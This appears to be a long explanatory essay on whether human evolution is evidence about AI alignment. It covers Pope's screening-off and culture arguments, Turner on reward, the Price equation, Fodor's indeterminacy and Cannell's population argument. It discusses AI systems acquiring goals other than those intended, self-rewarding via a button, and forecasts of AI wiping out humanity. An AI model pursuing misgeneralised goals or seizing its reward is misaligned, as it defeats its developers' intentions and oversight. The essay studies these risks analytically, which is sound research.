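Byrnes had no idea which route would make safe AGI easier, and expected very difficult inner alignment problems on both. His forecast has held up only in part. Engineers still write the learning algorithms, as he predicted. But he doubted that a model like GPT-3, whose weights stay fixed while it answers, would be enough for AGI by itself, and language models that work this way have since become far more capable. Gradient descent produces the reasoning inside these models without anyone designing it, which is closer to the picture Byrnes rejected.

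### Screening off

In 2022 Quintin Pope applied the comparison to goals in particular. Natural selection never acted on anyone's values directly. It shaped a genome, which builds a brain with a way of learning and a set of circuits that produce reward. The brain then acquires values from its experience. Once someone knows how a particular person learns, what that person finds rewarding and what has happened to them, the fact that selection favored fitness adds nothing to a prediction of the person's values. In symbols,

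P(values | learner, rewards, experience, selection for fitness) = P(values | learner, rewards, experience)

In statistical terms, the factors on the right "screen off" the influence of selection. Suppose a girl finds affection rewarding and grows up with a friendly dog. She will probably come to love dogs, and would be just as likely to if an engineer, rather than natural selection, had designed her reward circuits.

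Gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking, so it has no genome to work through. Pope therefore thinks that people who want to know how an AI's training will shape its values should ask how a person's rewards and experiences shape theirs. He gave five reasons:

1. AI training is more like a person's learning than like evolution. Both change the thinking system directly, and both adjust far more parameters than a genome contains.
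2. There are billions of people, with somewhat different rewards and experiences, but the human species evolved only once.
3. All those people cover a wider range of possible learning processes than the single history of their species does.
4. People are learning now, so researchers can observe them and run experiments, whereas much about the conditions of human evolution remains unknown.
5. Selection had almost no chance of making people value inclusive fitness, because none of them had the concept.

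People share nearly the same brain design and reward circuits, so the billionth person adds much less information than the second. Pope grants that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds but replies that the evolution of one species is an even smaller sample. This is a reason to prefer the comparison with human lifetime learning to the comparison with evolution, but not a reason to trust either very much. Pope later remarked that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

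In 2022, Pope also roughly weighted the evidence, giving about 60% to human learning, about 4% to evolution, and the remaining 36% to other sources, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and results from machine learning. He called the estimate "not very deeply considered". He later added a note saying that his weights had shifted quite a lot toward results from machine learning, because he had since learned more about why training finds some solutions rather than others. The note gives no new percentages.

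Screening off is sound as a claim about causes, but it also applies to developers. Their intentions can affect an AI only through the code, data and rewards they choose, so once those are known, the intentions add nothing to a prediction of what the AI will value. Pope accepts this. It is still an open question how well developers can choose code, data and rewards that lead to the values they want.

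*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, takes up that question. The optimist points out that natural selection gives very sparse feedback, based only on which alleles spread and not on why, so the drives it produces depend on many accidents of the environment. Developers can specify billions of input-output pairs, which leaves far less room for surprises. The pessimist answers that ancestral humans would also have looked well aligned to anyone who judged them by their fitness at the time. The optimist replies that a careful observer could have predicted that humans with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than allele frequencies.

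More feedback rules out more wrong goals. But if a wrong goal calls for the same behavior as the right one in all of the training data, no amount of feedback will rule it out, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors.

### Two training runs

Pope objects to the usual account of contraception, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. A deployed network has finished training and now receives unfamiliar inputs, but people alive today learn in the modern world, throughout their lives, from rewards and from errors in their predictions. An ancient hunter and a modern office worker are therefore the results of two separate training runs in different environments.

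Two copies of a network may well behave differently after training on different data. A human parallel to deployment would be an adult hunter-gatherer walking into a modern city and having to act on habits learned elsewhere.

Yudkowsky often uses ice cream as an example of a taste that natural selection did not directly favor, since nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, fat and salt. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) explains how people acquire this taste. Selection had favored brains that treat sugar, fat and salt as rewarding. A modern child tries ice cream, the reward circuits respond, and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out. Companies then sell whatever produces the strongest response. If eating ice cream had produced no reward, the child wouldn't have learned to want it. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't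 reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He adds that this is not easy, because developers often use reward functions that were themselves trained, and they don't know exactly what those functions reward.

The explanation still leaves a problem, but places it in the reward instead of the child's learning. Natural selection shaped the reward circuits in a world without ice cream, and in a world full of it they no longer track good nutrition. The child has learned to want what the circuits reward. A developer could run into the same problem by checking a reward function on one set of tasks and then using it to train an AI on others. The example therefore illustrates rewards that stop matching their purpose more than learners that ignore their rewards.

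The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection in October 2023 in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He asked why separate training runs should comfort anyone. If values depend on the details of each run, and developers keep training more capable systems on new data by new methods, good behavior in one system doesn't guarantee good behavior in the next. Pope found the objection baffling because, in his view, an AI's values can only come from its training. Both points can be true. Pope shows that modern humans are poor evidence about one network in new conditions, and Mowshowitz notes that developers also face the problem of repeated runs.

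### A concept that no ancestor had

The last of Pope's five reasons explains why people don't value inclusive fitness. Selection can only favor differences that exist. In the standard equation, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is the strength of a heritable trait in each individual and *w* is the number of offspring. Let *z* be the tendency to value inclusive fitness as such. Nobody in the Pleistocene knew about genes, so nobody could value their spread, and *z* was zero for everyone. A quantity that doesn't vary has no covariance with anything, so the average stayed at zero, however useful the trait might have been.

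Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued to Pope that if reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value fitness. Pope compared natural selection to someone trying to land a plane at a particular airport by adjusting the shape of the fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

As Hubinger and colleagues had noted, an AI can learn such concepts from the text it is trained on. If humans don't pursue fitness mainly because they lacked the concept of it, the human example is weak evidence about whether developers can give an AI a goal that it already understands.

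One critic replied that people could have evolved to pursue fitness more closely without having the concept of inclusive fitness. Ancestral people could recognize and count their grandchildren, and a strong desire for many surviving grandchildren would have tracked fitness far better than today's mixture of motives. But selection didn't make that desire dominant. The critic reported finding a couple of grandchildren nicer to imagine than none, but a hundred worse, and usually caring more about comfort, curiosity and status than about either. So the lack of a concept can't fully explain why people don't pursue fitness.

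The critic listed other possible reasons. Ancestral people may have had too little time or foresight to work out how each choice would affect their grandchildren. Selection may have had to adapt older motives, or there may have been no simple genetic change that would strengthen this one. Limited time for thinking also affects AI systems, and training may also build on whatever was useful earlier. The genome controls thought only indirectly, but this is less of an issue for gradient descent.

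A defender of Pope's view answered that selection could favor a goal such as having grandchildren only if people wanted it and planned for it, the plans succeeded, and genes could make such planning more common. People did not want inclusive fitness, so it failed the first condition. They did want grandchildren, but their plans may not have succeeded, or genes may not have been able to make the planning more common. The defender conceded that this explanation made Pope's view consistent with the evidence but did not make it better than its rivals.

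In their models, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels found that an agent that misjudges its situation does better with an appetite for food than with only a desire for descendants. A single-minded desire for grandchildren might have led ancestral people to make worse decisions than hunger and fear did. If so, the absence of that desire doesn't show that selection favored it but failed to produce it.

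Even if the missing-concept argument fully explains the human case, an AI could understand a goal without adopting it. A trained network contains many concepts, and training has to attach the network's motives to the right one. Some concepts may be too unclear for this to work. A reader asked Pope how an AI would learn to value doing what is right when professional philosophers disagree about what that means.

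### Why people refuse reward

If lifetime learning is the better comparison, the training objective is the brain's own reward rather than fitness. People don't simply maximize that reward either. Turner explained why in an essay for AI researchers, many of whom assumed that a system trained by reward would end up wanting reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite produces reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the shop is nearby". Turner says that reward "chisels" these patterns of thought into the learner. Few of the thoughts were about reward, so the person becomes more likely to meet friends for pizza, but not necessarily more interested in stimulating the reward circuits.

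Suppose a human presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can, and the AI later discovers that it could press the button itself. Turner argues that it has no motive to do so, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash and not about the button. It would also have a reason to refuse, because pressing the button would make it care about button-pressing and leave the trash on the floor.

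Turner agrees that training selects for systems that get high reward, but argues that this doesn't mean they optimize for reward. Evolution selected for fitness and didn't produce creatures that optimize for fitness. Although Turner opposes the usual comparison with evolution, he relies here on the weak form of the evolution argument. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, such as completing the task.

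Some theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain learning methods will find the behavior with the highest reward. One such method repeatedly updates the value *V* of each situation *s* by

*V*(*s*) ← max over *a* of [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)]

where *a* is an action, *r* the immediate reward, γ the discount for delay and *s*′ the next situation. With γ at 0.99, a drug worth a million units of reward but 1,000 steps away has a present value of about 43. A learner that computed this would set off to get the drug rather than eat a meal worth 10. Turner's point is that real learners never carry out the full calculation. An agent that tried every possible action at least once would soon kill itself, so real agents leave many rewards undiscovered, and people can decline to try cocaine.

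Turner later limited the argument to "model-free" methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without having it predict the results of its actions. This limit fits poorly with an analogy to humans, who often plan by imagining consequences. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner has also withdrawn one of his reasons, the assumption that a system would acquire other values before it learned what reward was, as children do. Language models have already read about reward by the time reward-based training begins.

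Pope gives the example of a button that would wirehead a person, giving them the greatest possible reward, but would also kill a beloved family member. Most people wouldn't press it. Their refusal counts as misalignment with the brain's training signal, because they predictably fail to maximize reward when given a new option. Pope says that humans are not inner aligned and that the human example doesn't make inner alignment look easy.

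But this kind of misalignment is much less alarming than the kind MIRI forecast. People value much of what they found rewarding as they grew up. Pope expects that someone who has always loved dogs would not wipe them out after gaining great power over the future. If an AI's values stayed as close to what its makers had rewarded, the makers might be content for it to value those things more than the reward itself.

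The lifetime comparison supports the weak form of the evolution argument and makes the strong form less plausible. It doesn't refute the strong form, because nobody has observed a person whose abilities grew as far beyond other people's as the forecasts describe. Pope admits that many people would ruin themselves through reckless changes to their own minds. Some people also choose something close to the button, like the Efe smokers who traded chances to earn food for a handful of cannabis.

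### The human jump in ability

The sharp left turn also requires a sudden gain in ability, for which humans are again the main precedent. In April 2023 Pope argued that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and only changes in the genome pass to the next generation. Humans began to use culture to pass on part of what they had learned.

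Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Natural selection makes one update in the same time. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome. If culture kept only one part in a million, it would advance about 1,200 times faster, which would still be a large jump. Both figures assume that one brain update is worth one generation of selection. That is a guess, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better.

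On this account, about a billion times more optimization had gone into learning within lifetimes than into the genome, but what each individual learned was lost at death. Once culture let people pass on what they learned, that knowledge accumulated and human capabilities rose suddenly. AI developers have no comparable source of sudden gains, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all of a model's predecessors together would have used only about 11% as much as that model, so recovering their work would add little.

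Pope says the same mechanism would produce a sharp left turn only if developers built an inner learner whose objective left out what they wanted, gave it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

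Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects these routes to produce a smaller jump than culture did, with more chance to experiment along the way. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. He is more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data, because the feedback could gradually shift their values away from human ones.

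The essay won a first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The prize prompted two replies in October 2023. Mowshowitz argues that the human jump must be evidence of some kind. If civilization had developed smoothly over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, he reasons, everyone would have taken that as good news about AI, so what actually happened must be at least slightly bad news.

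Pope answered with a rule of probability. Let *G* be the hypothesis that optimization processes have a general tendency to produce sharp left turns. Then

odds of *G* after the evidence = odds before × P(human jump | *G*) / P(human jump | not *G*)

If culture alone made the human jump nearly certain, both probabilities are close to 1, and the odds don't change. How much the jump matters therefore depends on how confident someone is in Pope's explanation. Suppose someone gives *G* a 20% chance and thinks the jump had a 10% chance of happening if both *G* and Pope's explanation are false. If they are 80% sure of the explanation, the jump raises the chance of *G* from 20% to about 23%. If they are only 30% sure, it rises to about 40%.

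Mowshowitz also thinks AI research resembles culture more than Pope allows. He compares AI systems that do research to people working out how to teach others, and those that produce training data to people writing books for their children. Many copies of a human-level researcher, running at machine speed, might accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. He argues that the success of alignment techniques across systems of similar ability doesn't address a forecast about much more capable systems. Pope rates the resemblance to culture as low for AI research and moderate for AI-produced training data. He adds that a sharp left turn requires existing alignment to break, in addition to fast progress.

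Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the history. Animals had many ways to pass on information without genes, including imitation, parental teaching and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another perform it, which could support a great deal of imitation. Kulveit asks why earlier animals hadn't already passed on more knowledge if doing so was so valuable and they had the means.

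Kulveit proposes instead that culture began a second evolutionary search, which took off once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. It ran faster than genetic evolution and found fire, language and trade. Our ancestors may have lacked a particular discovery rather than the capacity to transmit more information. Kulveit imagines a world where repeating the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by half. Creatures there could have plenty of capacity and still gain nothing until they found the spell. If AI systems could make such discoveries, their progress might be sudden too.

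One reader objected that beaver dams and imitation can't pass on general knowledge about the world, and that only symbolic language made it possible to accumulate such knowledge. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of invention that could cause a sudden change. Another reader argued that a greater capacity to pass on knowledge can't by itself explain why farming and cities began only about 12,000 years ago, and independently in several places, when *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago.

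These dates suggest that Pope's explanation is incomplete, but they also fit poorly with Soares's picture of a mind that becomes generally capable and loses its alignment at the same time. As far as anyone can tell, the first farmers had much the same brains and basic desires as people today. Human abilities grew as knowledge accumulated outside individual brains, and old desires stopped serving fitness because the environment changed.

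Byrnes later reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and revised the analogy. He replaces natural selection with an imagined designer called Ev, who gives humans a taste for sugar and an urge to explore. Both work well in the world Ev has in mind, but Ev doesn't foresee soft drinks or people who satisfy their curiosity indoors with video games. Ev corresponds to an AI's programmers, and a human lifetime to the AI's training. This version avoids Pope's objection because it doesn't compare natural selection with gradient descent.

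Byrnes also considers the opposite case, that alignment might generalize farther than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. Natural selection doesn't correct a child who starts to learn the wrong thing, whereas developers can inspect a system during training and change its data or rewards. They lose some of that advantage when an AI learns on its own in situations they didn't choose, and Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

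## Whether evolution has a goal that humans could fail to share

Unlike Byrnes's imaginary designer, Ev, natural selection can't be disappointed by how people turned out, because it wants nothing. Critics of the evolution argument therefore ask what humans are supposed to be misaligned with. Some object that evolution is not an agent. Others argue that selection doesn't maximize any fixed quantity, or that there is no fact about exactly what it selects for. Writers often conflate these objections, but answering one may not answer the others.

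### A process that wants nothing

Peralice points out that evolution isn't a person, but thinks this flaw in the analogy is easy to repair, because a reader can imagine a goal for evolution and carry on. A commenter on peralice's essay says that gradient descent has no goals either, and compares the people who start a training run to a hypothetical alien who put the first replicator on Earth four billion years ago.

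Suppose such an alien had existed and wanted a planet of creatures devoted to spreading their genes. If it never intervened again, every mutation and every death would have happened just as it did, and people would still have invented contraception. The alien's wish would give evolution a goal without changing anything about humans. So humans can still be an example of the weak form of the argument without an agent behind evolution.

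The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that there is a sharp line between agents and everything else. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends using this method on genes, together with the mathematics of population genetics.

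Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, argues that natural selection and a human engineer differ only in degree. Selection can only filter the variants that happen to arise, but some engineers also adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and even a brilliant engineer may miss the best design. Dennett accepted that selection can fail to reach its supposed goals. When one of his critics claimed that snails facing a parasite that castrates them would evolve the best response, he replied that they might not, and that the parasite could then wipe out both the snails and itself.

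On this view, describing fitness as evolution's goal is reasonable as long as it helps predict what evolves. The description works well for Parker's dung flies but less well for people with contraceptives.

Another philosopher, Samir Okasha, is stricter. According to Wilson's review of his 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts some talk of organisms as agents but thinks that treating selection as an agent often causes confusion. A biologist can usefully describe a cactus as trying to survive and its spines as a strategy. This works if the organism has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness.

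A single organism can lack unity of purpose. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria make the plant unable to produce pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, so stopping pollen production can help those genes spread, but it isn't a goal of the plant. Wilson replies that humans also count as agents despite a lot of inner conflict. If unity comes in degrees, it is hard to say exactly when a biologist must stop talking about an organism's goals.

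"Humans are misaligned with evolution" describes evolution as having a goal, a way of talking that Okasha distrusts. But the claim can be made without mentioning a goal. Genes spread because of their effects on reproduction, and people now avoid reproducing by using brains that those genes helped build. Gardner (2019), a biologist's reply to Okasha, defends the language of agents, arguing that it matters more for a scientific concept to be useful than to be philosophically tidy.

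### What increases under selection

Even the reworded claim treats reproduction as the standard for selection. The next objection is that selection by this standard does not make any fixed quantity keep rising. Separating selection's effects on a population from those of other causes helps in assessing this objection.

The equation used earlier to explain why nobody evolved to value inclusive fitness covered only selection. The full version, which George Price published in the early 1970s, has a second term:

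change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / average *w*

As before, *z* is a trait and *w* is an individual's number of offspring. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, whether it comes from mutation, the shuffling of genes or a change in the surroundings.

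Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, concerns the case where the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so in the simplest case

change in average fitness due to selection = variance in fitness / average fitness

Variance is never negative, so selection by itself never lowers average fitness. In sexual species, the relevant variance is the part that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes.

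Suppose a sooty wood contains equal numbers of light moths, which leave 3 surviving offspring each, and dark moths, which leave 4. Suppose also that all offspring have their parent's color. Average fitness is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the formula gives a rise of 0.25 / 3.5, or about 0.071. The next generation has four dark moths for every three light ones, so its average fitness is about 3.571, which matches the formula. After seven generations, 88% of the moths are dark.

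If the birds also get better at catching moths, so that every moth in the next generation leaves 0.1 fewer offspring, selection still contributes a rise of 0.071, but average fitness falls by 0.029 overall. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, describes the second term as a change in the frame of reference and notes that it cancels the first in standard examples. The two terms must cancel in a population of constant size, because each individual leaves one successor on average however well adapted the species becomes.

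In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen defends Fisher's idea of isolating the change due to selection as simple and robust, though he says others have regarded its biological significance as problematic since 1972. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* presents the theorem as a powerful result that follows from the definitions of fitness and "due to natural selection". Neither interpretation implies that fitness rises overall.

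Selection also depends on how much individuals reproduce relative to others in their population. If everyone has twice as many children, no allele's share changes. This matters for the dispute between Jacob Cannell and a critic over whether the size of the human population makes humanity an evolutionary success.

### Trees, toxins and a moving target

A critic of the evolution argument used two examples from a biology textbook to show that selection doesn't steadily improve anything. In the first, some of the bushes in a population evolve trunks. The plants with trunks spread because they shade their neighbors and take their water and nutrients. But growing a trunk takes a lot of resources, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

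The invented numbers below show how this can happen. The number of fruit each plant produces stands for its fitness.

| | Surrounded by bushes | Surrounded by trees |
|---|---|---|
| A bush | 10 | 4 |
| A tree | 12 | 6 |

A tree does better than a bush whether it grows among bushes or among trees, so trees take over, and average fitness falls from 10 to 6. Fisher's theorem still holds. If the harm from shade grows in proportion to the number of trees, then when half the plants are trees, selection adds 0.125 to average fitness in one generation while the extra shade subtracts 0.375. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves a version that allows each type's fitness to depend on the other types. It relates the variance in fitness to how fast the population's makeup changes, rather than to any improvement.

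In the second example, selection reverses direction. Some bacteria evolve a toxin and its antidote, and kill off their rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy, so bacteria that stop producing it outcompete the rest. Without the toxin, the antidote is a waste too, so it also disappears. The population is then defenseless, so both can spread again. The color of peppered moths in England reversed similarly as soot from factories darkened the cities and later cleared.

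The critic concludes that no single thing was under selection the whole time. No single trait was, but the evolution argument doesn't depend on one. In every round, the plants or bacteria that left more descendants spread. The examples do refute the idea that selection always makes a population better at reproducing.

Birch explains why these claims are easy to mix up. According to *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the idea of selection as fitness maximization has a poor reputation among population geneticists, but the view that organisms behave as if trying to maximize their fitness is still widespread in other fields. *Fitness Maximization* (Birch 2017) distinguishes four principles of fitness maximization and argues that none of them implies any of the others. In the forest above, average fitness has fallen by 40%, yet each tree produces more fruit than a bush would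 in its place.

In his formal Darwinism project, Grafen tried to justify the view that individual organisms act like maximizers by proving links between changes in gene frequencies and an individual trying to maximize its fitness. Roughly, if every individual does as well as it could, selection changes nothing and no available variant can spread. If some do better than others, selection favors their genes. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends the mathematics to fluctuating environments and very general genetics, but says the significance of such theorems is still unsettled.

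These links don't guarantee that the best possible behavior arises by mutation, or that a population stabilizes once it does. Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists need evidence for it in each case. *The purpose of adaptation* takes the opposite view, treating Fisher's theorem as a formal reason to expect organisms that look as if fitness were their purpose, even if they don't achieve it perfectly.

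The evolution argument works if, for a very long time, differences in reproduction determined which genes spread. But it is weaker if selection favored different motives in different places and periods. Humans would then have a mixture of motives partly because their ancestors faced different pressures, and a training process with a constant target might not produce such a mixture.

### The moth breeder

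The same critic thinks that even "selection for fitness" is misleading, and gives an example in which a human does the selecting. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths. Each moth carries two copies of a gene that has a pale allele and a dark allele. The breeder breeds every moth that looks pale enough, and each of those passes on 100 copies of the gene.

| Alleles carried | Moths | Chosen to breed | Pale copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
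|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pale | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The original moths carried 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones, so the pale allele's frequency was 0.6. It is now 5,400 / 8,000, or 0.675. The fitness of each allele is the number of copies passed on for each copy at the start:

pale: 5,400 / 120 = 45

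dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The average fitness over all 200 original copies is 40. Multiplying the pale allele's old frequency by its fitness relative to this average gives 0.6 × 45 / 40 = 0.675, as expected. If the breeder keeps the same taste and the moths mate at random, average fitness rises to about 41.9 in the next generation because more moths suit that taste.

The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to increase the moths' fitness. The fitness figures of 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeder's preference favored one allele over the other. If the breeder had preferred dark moths and applied the opposite rule, the pale allele's fitness would have been 30 and the dark allele's 42.5. Whatever the breeder prefers has the higher fitness by definition. The critic adds that the equations are the same when birds decide which moths survive. On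 this view, fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target.

If that is right, the usual comparison is wrong to match fitness with the loss function. The breeder's preference corresponds to the loss function, because someone chose it in advance and could have chosen differently. Allele fitness is more like the size of the resulting change to the weights. A supporter of the critic similarly argued that reward, in the simplest training rule, only multiplies the size of each weight update.

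The critic therefore compares people with the traits that selection favored, such as care for offspring and sexual jealousy, and finds that people still have them. One reader asked what could ever count against this comparison, since it is hardly surprising that people have two eyes if evolution selected them to have two eyes. The critic's claim does have some content, because it would be false if modern life had erased the old motives. But it is less reassuring about AI than it sounds. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent also does what its training favored when it goes to red things, although its designers wanted it to go to doors.

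### Traits and molecules

Some writers say evolution's goal is to make as many copies as possible of certain molecules. Peralice objects that selection spreads inherited traits, and that DNA matters only because it passes them on. DNA takes up very little of an animal's resources, so an animal could easily carry several spare copies of its genome in every cell. If the number of molecules mattered, selection would favor such animals. But human red blood cells discard their nuclei, which contain their DNA, because extra copies do nothing for the next generation unless they end up in offspring. Peralice mentions exceptions, such as stretches of DNA that copy themselves to other places in the genome.

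Whether fitness is measured by DNA or by inherited traits affects which human attitudes count as departures from it. Soares asks whether parents would feel that almost everything of value was lost if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. Most parents probably wouldn't, which looks like a striking departure if the standard is DNA. If the standard is inherited traits, there might be no loss as long as the children kept those traits and passed them on. Declining to donate sperm is a better example, because a donor's biological children inherit both his DNA and his traits.

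### Frogs, zinnias and what selection selects for

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more radical doubt in *Against Darwinism*, beginning with frogs that snap at flies. If nearly all small black specks are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at specks eat the same meals and leave the same number of descendants. So the frogs' success doesn't show whether selection favored them for catching flies or for catching specks.

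When a person does the selecting, their intentions determine which trait is selected for. Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The flowers that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, so she gets elaborate roots too. But she selects for price, and would choose different flowers if her customers' tastes changed. Natural selection has no such intentions. General laws about which traits win might determine what is selected for instead, but Fodor doubts that there are any, since whether it helps an animal to be large or green depends on its other traits and its surroundings. He concludes that natural selection can't explain why creatures have the traits they do. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*.

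Most of the replies appeal to causes. Blackburn (2007), in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, a letter to the *London Review of Books*, points out that eyes help an animal survive because they are sensitive to light, not because they add a little weight. Fodor had also asked whether selection favored polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. Blackburn thinks it was obviously for matching, since mountain hares change color with the seasons. In a letter printed below Blackburn's, Tim Lewens suggests dyeing the bears green. If they did worse, that would be evidence of selection both for being white and for matching the snow. Lewens sees no need to choose between the two, because the bears match the snow by being white.

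According to the philosopher Elliott Sober's *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. An experimenter could muffle the noise, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harms the animal. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together. These experiments require a mind, but the causes existed before anyone investigated them.

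Sober also thinks biology has general principles of the kind Fodor doubts. One comes from Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose 60 males and 40 females have 120 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 2 offspring and females 3. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, selection favors parents who produce daughters. This holds in any population that meets these conditions, whatever the species.

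Sober's reply works for hearts but is harder to apply to motives. Fodor asks, for example, whether natural selection favors creatures that care about their children or creatures that care only about spreading their genotypes. Sober's test would look for cases in which the two motives led to different behavior, such as a parent raising an unrelated child. Selection could favor one motive over the other only where ancestral parents met such cases. In all other cases both motives had the same effect on reproduction, so the history of selection gives no basis for distinguishing them.

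This indeterminacy supports the evolution argument more than it undermines it, because the red doors example has the same problem. As with Granny, there is a fact about what developers intend, but gradient descent responds only to the score.

### Replies about AI training

One defender of the evolution argument answered the point about shifting targets with the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Early in training, a tactic may work well because the program's opponents are weak, then stop earning a reward once they learn to counter it. The critic replied that AlphaGo's training always rewarded winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning until it wins reliably, then for losing until it loses reliably, and then for winning again.

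The critic's comparison treats making the toxin as the equivalent of winning. It seems more natural to treat making the toxin as a tactic and leaving more descendants as the win, in which case the target never changes. The critic's point about what each process produces is stronger. Rewards consistently pushed AlphaGo toward one kind of result, a board on which it holds more territory, while human ancestors acquired many motives, some closely tied to having children and others only loosely. The defender suspected that AlphaGo also has many separate drives for different situations, but admitted that this is hard to check without better ways of seeing inside the network.

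The defender also argued that a single fixed goal is irrelevant. Abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify very little about what to do, so they can lead to behavior that no ancestor ever showed, such as eradicating smallpox. The critic answered that people in the distant past would have understood that achievement and might have cheered the doctors as heroes. If an AI similarly extended its values to new situations, its makers would generally be happy with the result. This exchange matters mainly for the strong form of the argument, since both sides accept that old drives can produce very new behavior.

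Soares grants that evolution can't want anything, but says that this doesn't make the situation any better. He argues that if evolution could tell people it had wanted them to stick to their genes, they wouldn't particularly care. He expects an AI to regard its makers the same way by default, and to notice that human wishes aren't entirely coherent either.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clearly stated wish would be enough to control an AI that already has other goals, but it doesn't address the critic's main point about how the AI gets its goals. Training toward a consistent target might produce the intended goal, and then the AI would have no separate goals that could conflict with its makers' wishes. The critic even suggests that an AI trained only to care about human well-being might do so more reliably than people care about their children, because selection also gave people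 many competing concerns.

That is a reasonable hope, but developers don't always hold the target fixed. They typically train a language model first to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. Even a constant target and a clear intention can produce an unwanted result, as when breeders selected the hens that laid best and got violent hens.

Developers have one clear advantage over the imaginary alien, because they can test an AI and change its training if they dislike the results. But a mistaken motive in an AI may take longer to show than a mistake by the moth breeder, which would appear in the color of the next generation's wings.

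## Whether humans have in fact served fitness well

Even if natural selection has no goal, humans can be judged by how well they have reproduced, and by one measure, population size, they have done extremely well. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion, while no other species of great ape numbers more than a few hundred thousand. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, concludes that humans are an example of alignment succeeding.

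### Eight billion people

Cannell gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score more than four orders of magnitude higher, or above 10,000. The claim holds as long as a typical ape species has fewer than 820,000 members.

Cannell compares this with MIRI's forecast that AI will wipe out humanity, an outcome that scores zero by human standards. The equivalent for natural selection would have been a species that became too intelligent to bother reproducing. Instead, he writes, the jump in human ability brought what was probably the fastest rise in success of any species. He thinks Soares's point that people don't reason about fitness is a criticism of one detail of a design that works. He argues that a brain running on 20 watts does better with proxies than with explicit calculations of fitness. This agrees with the economists' models, in which an appetite for food works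 better than a desire for descendants alone.

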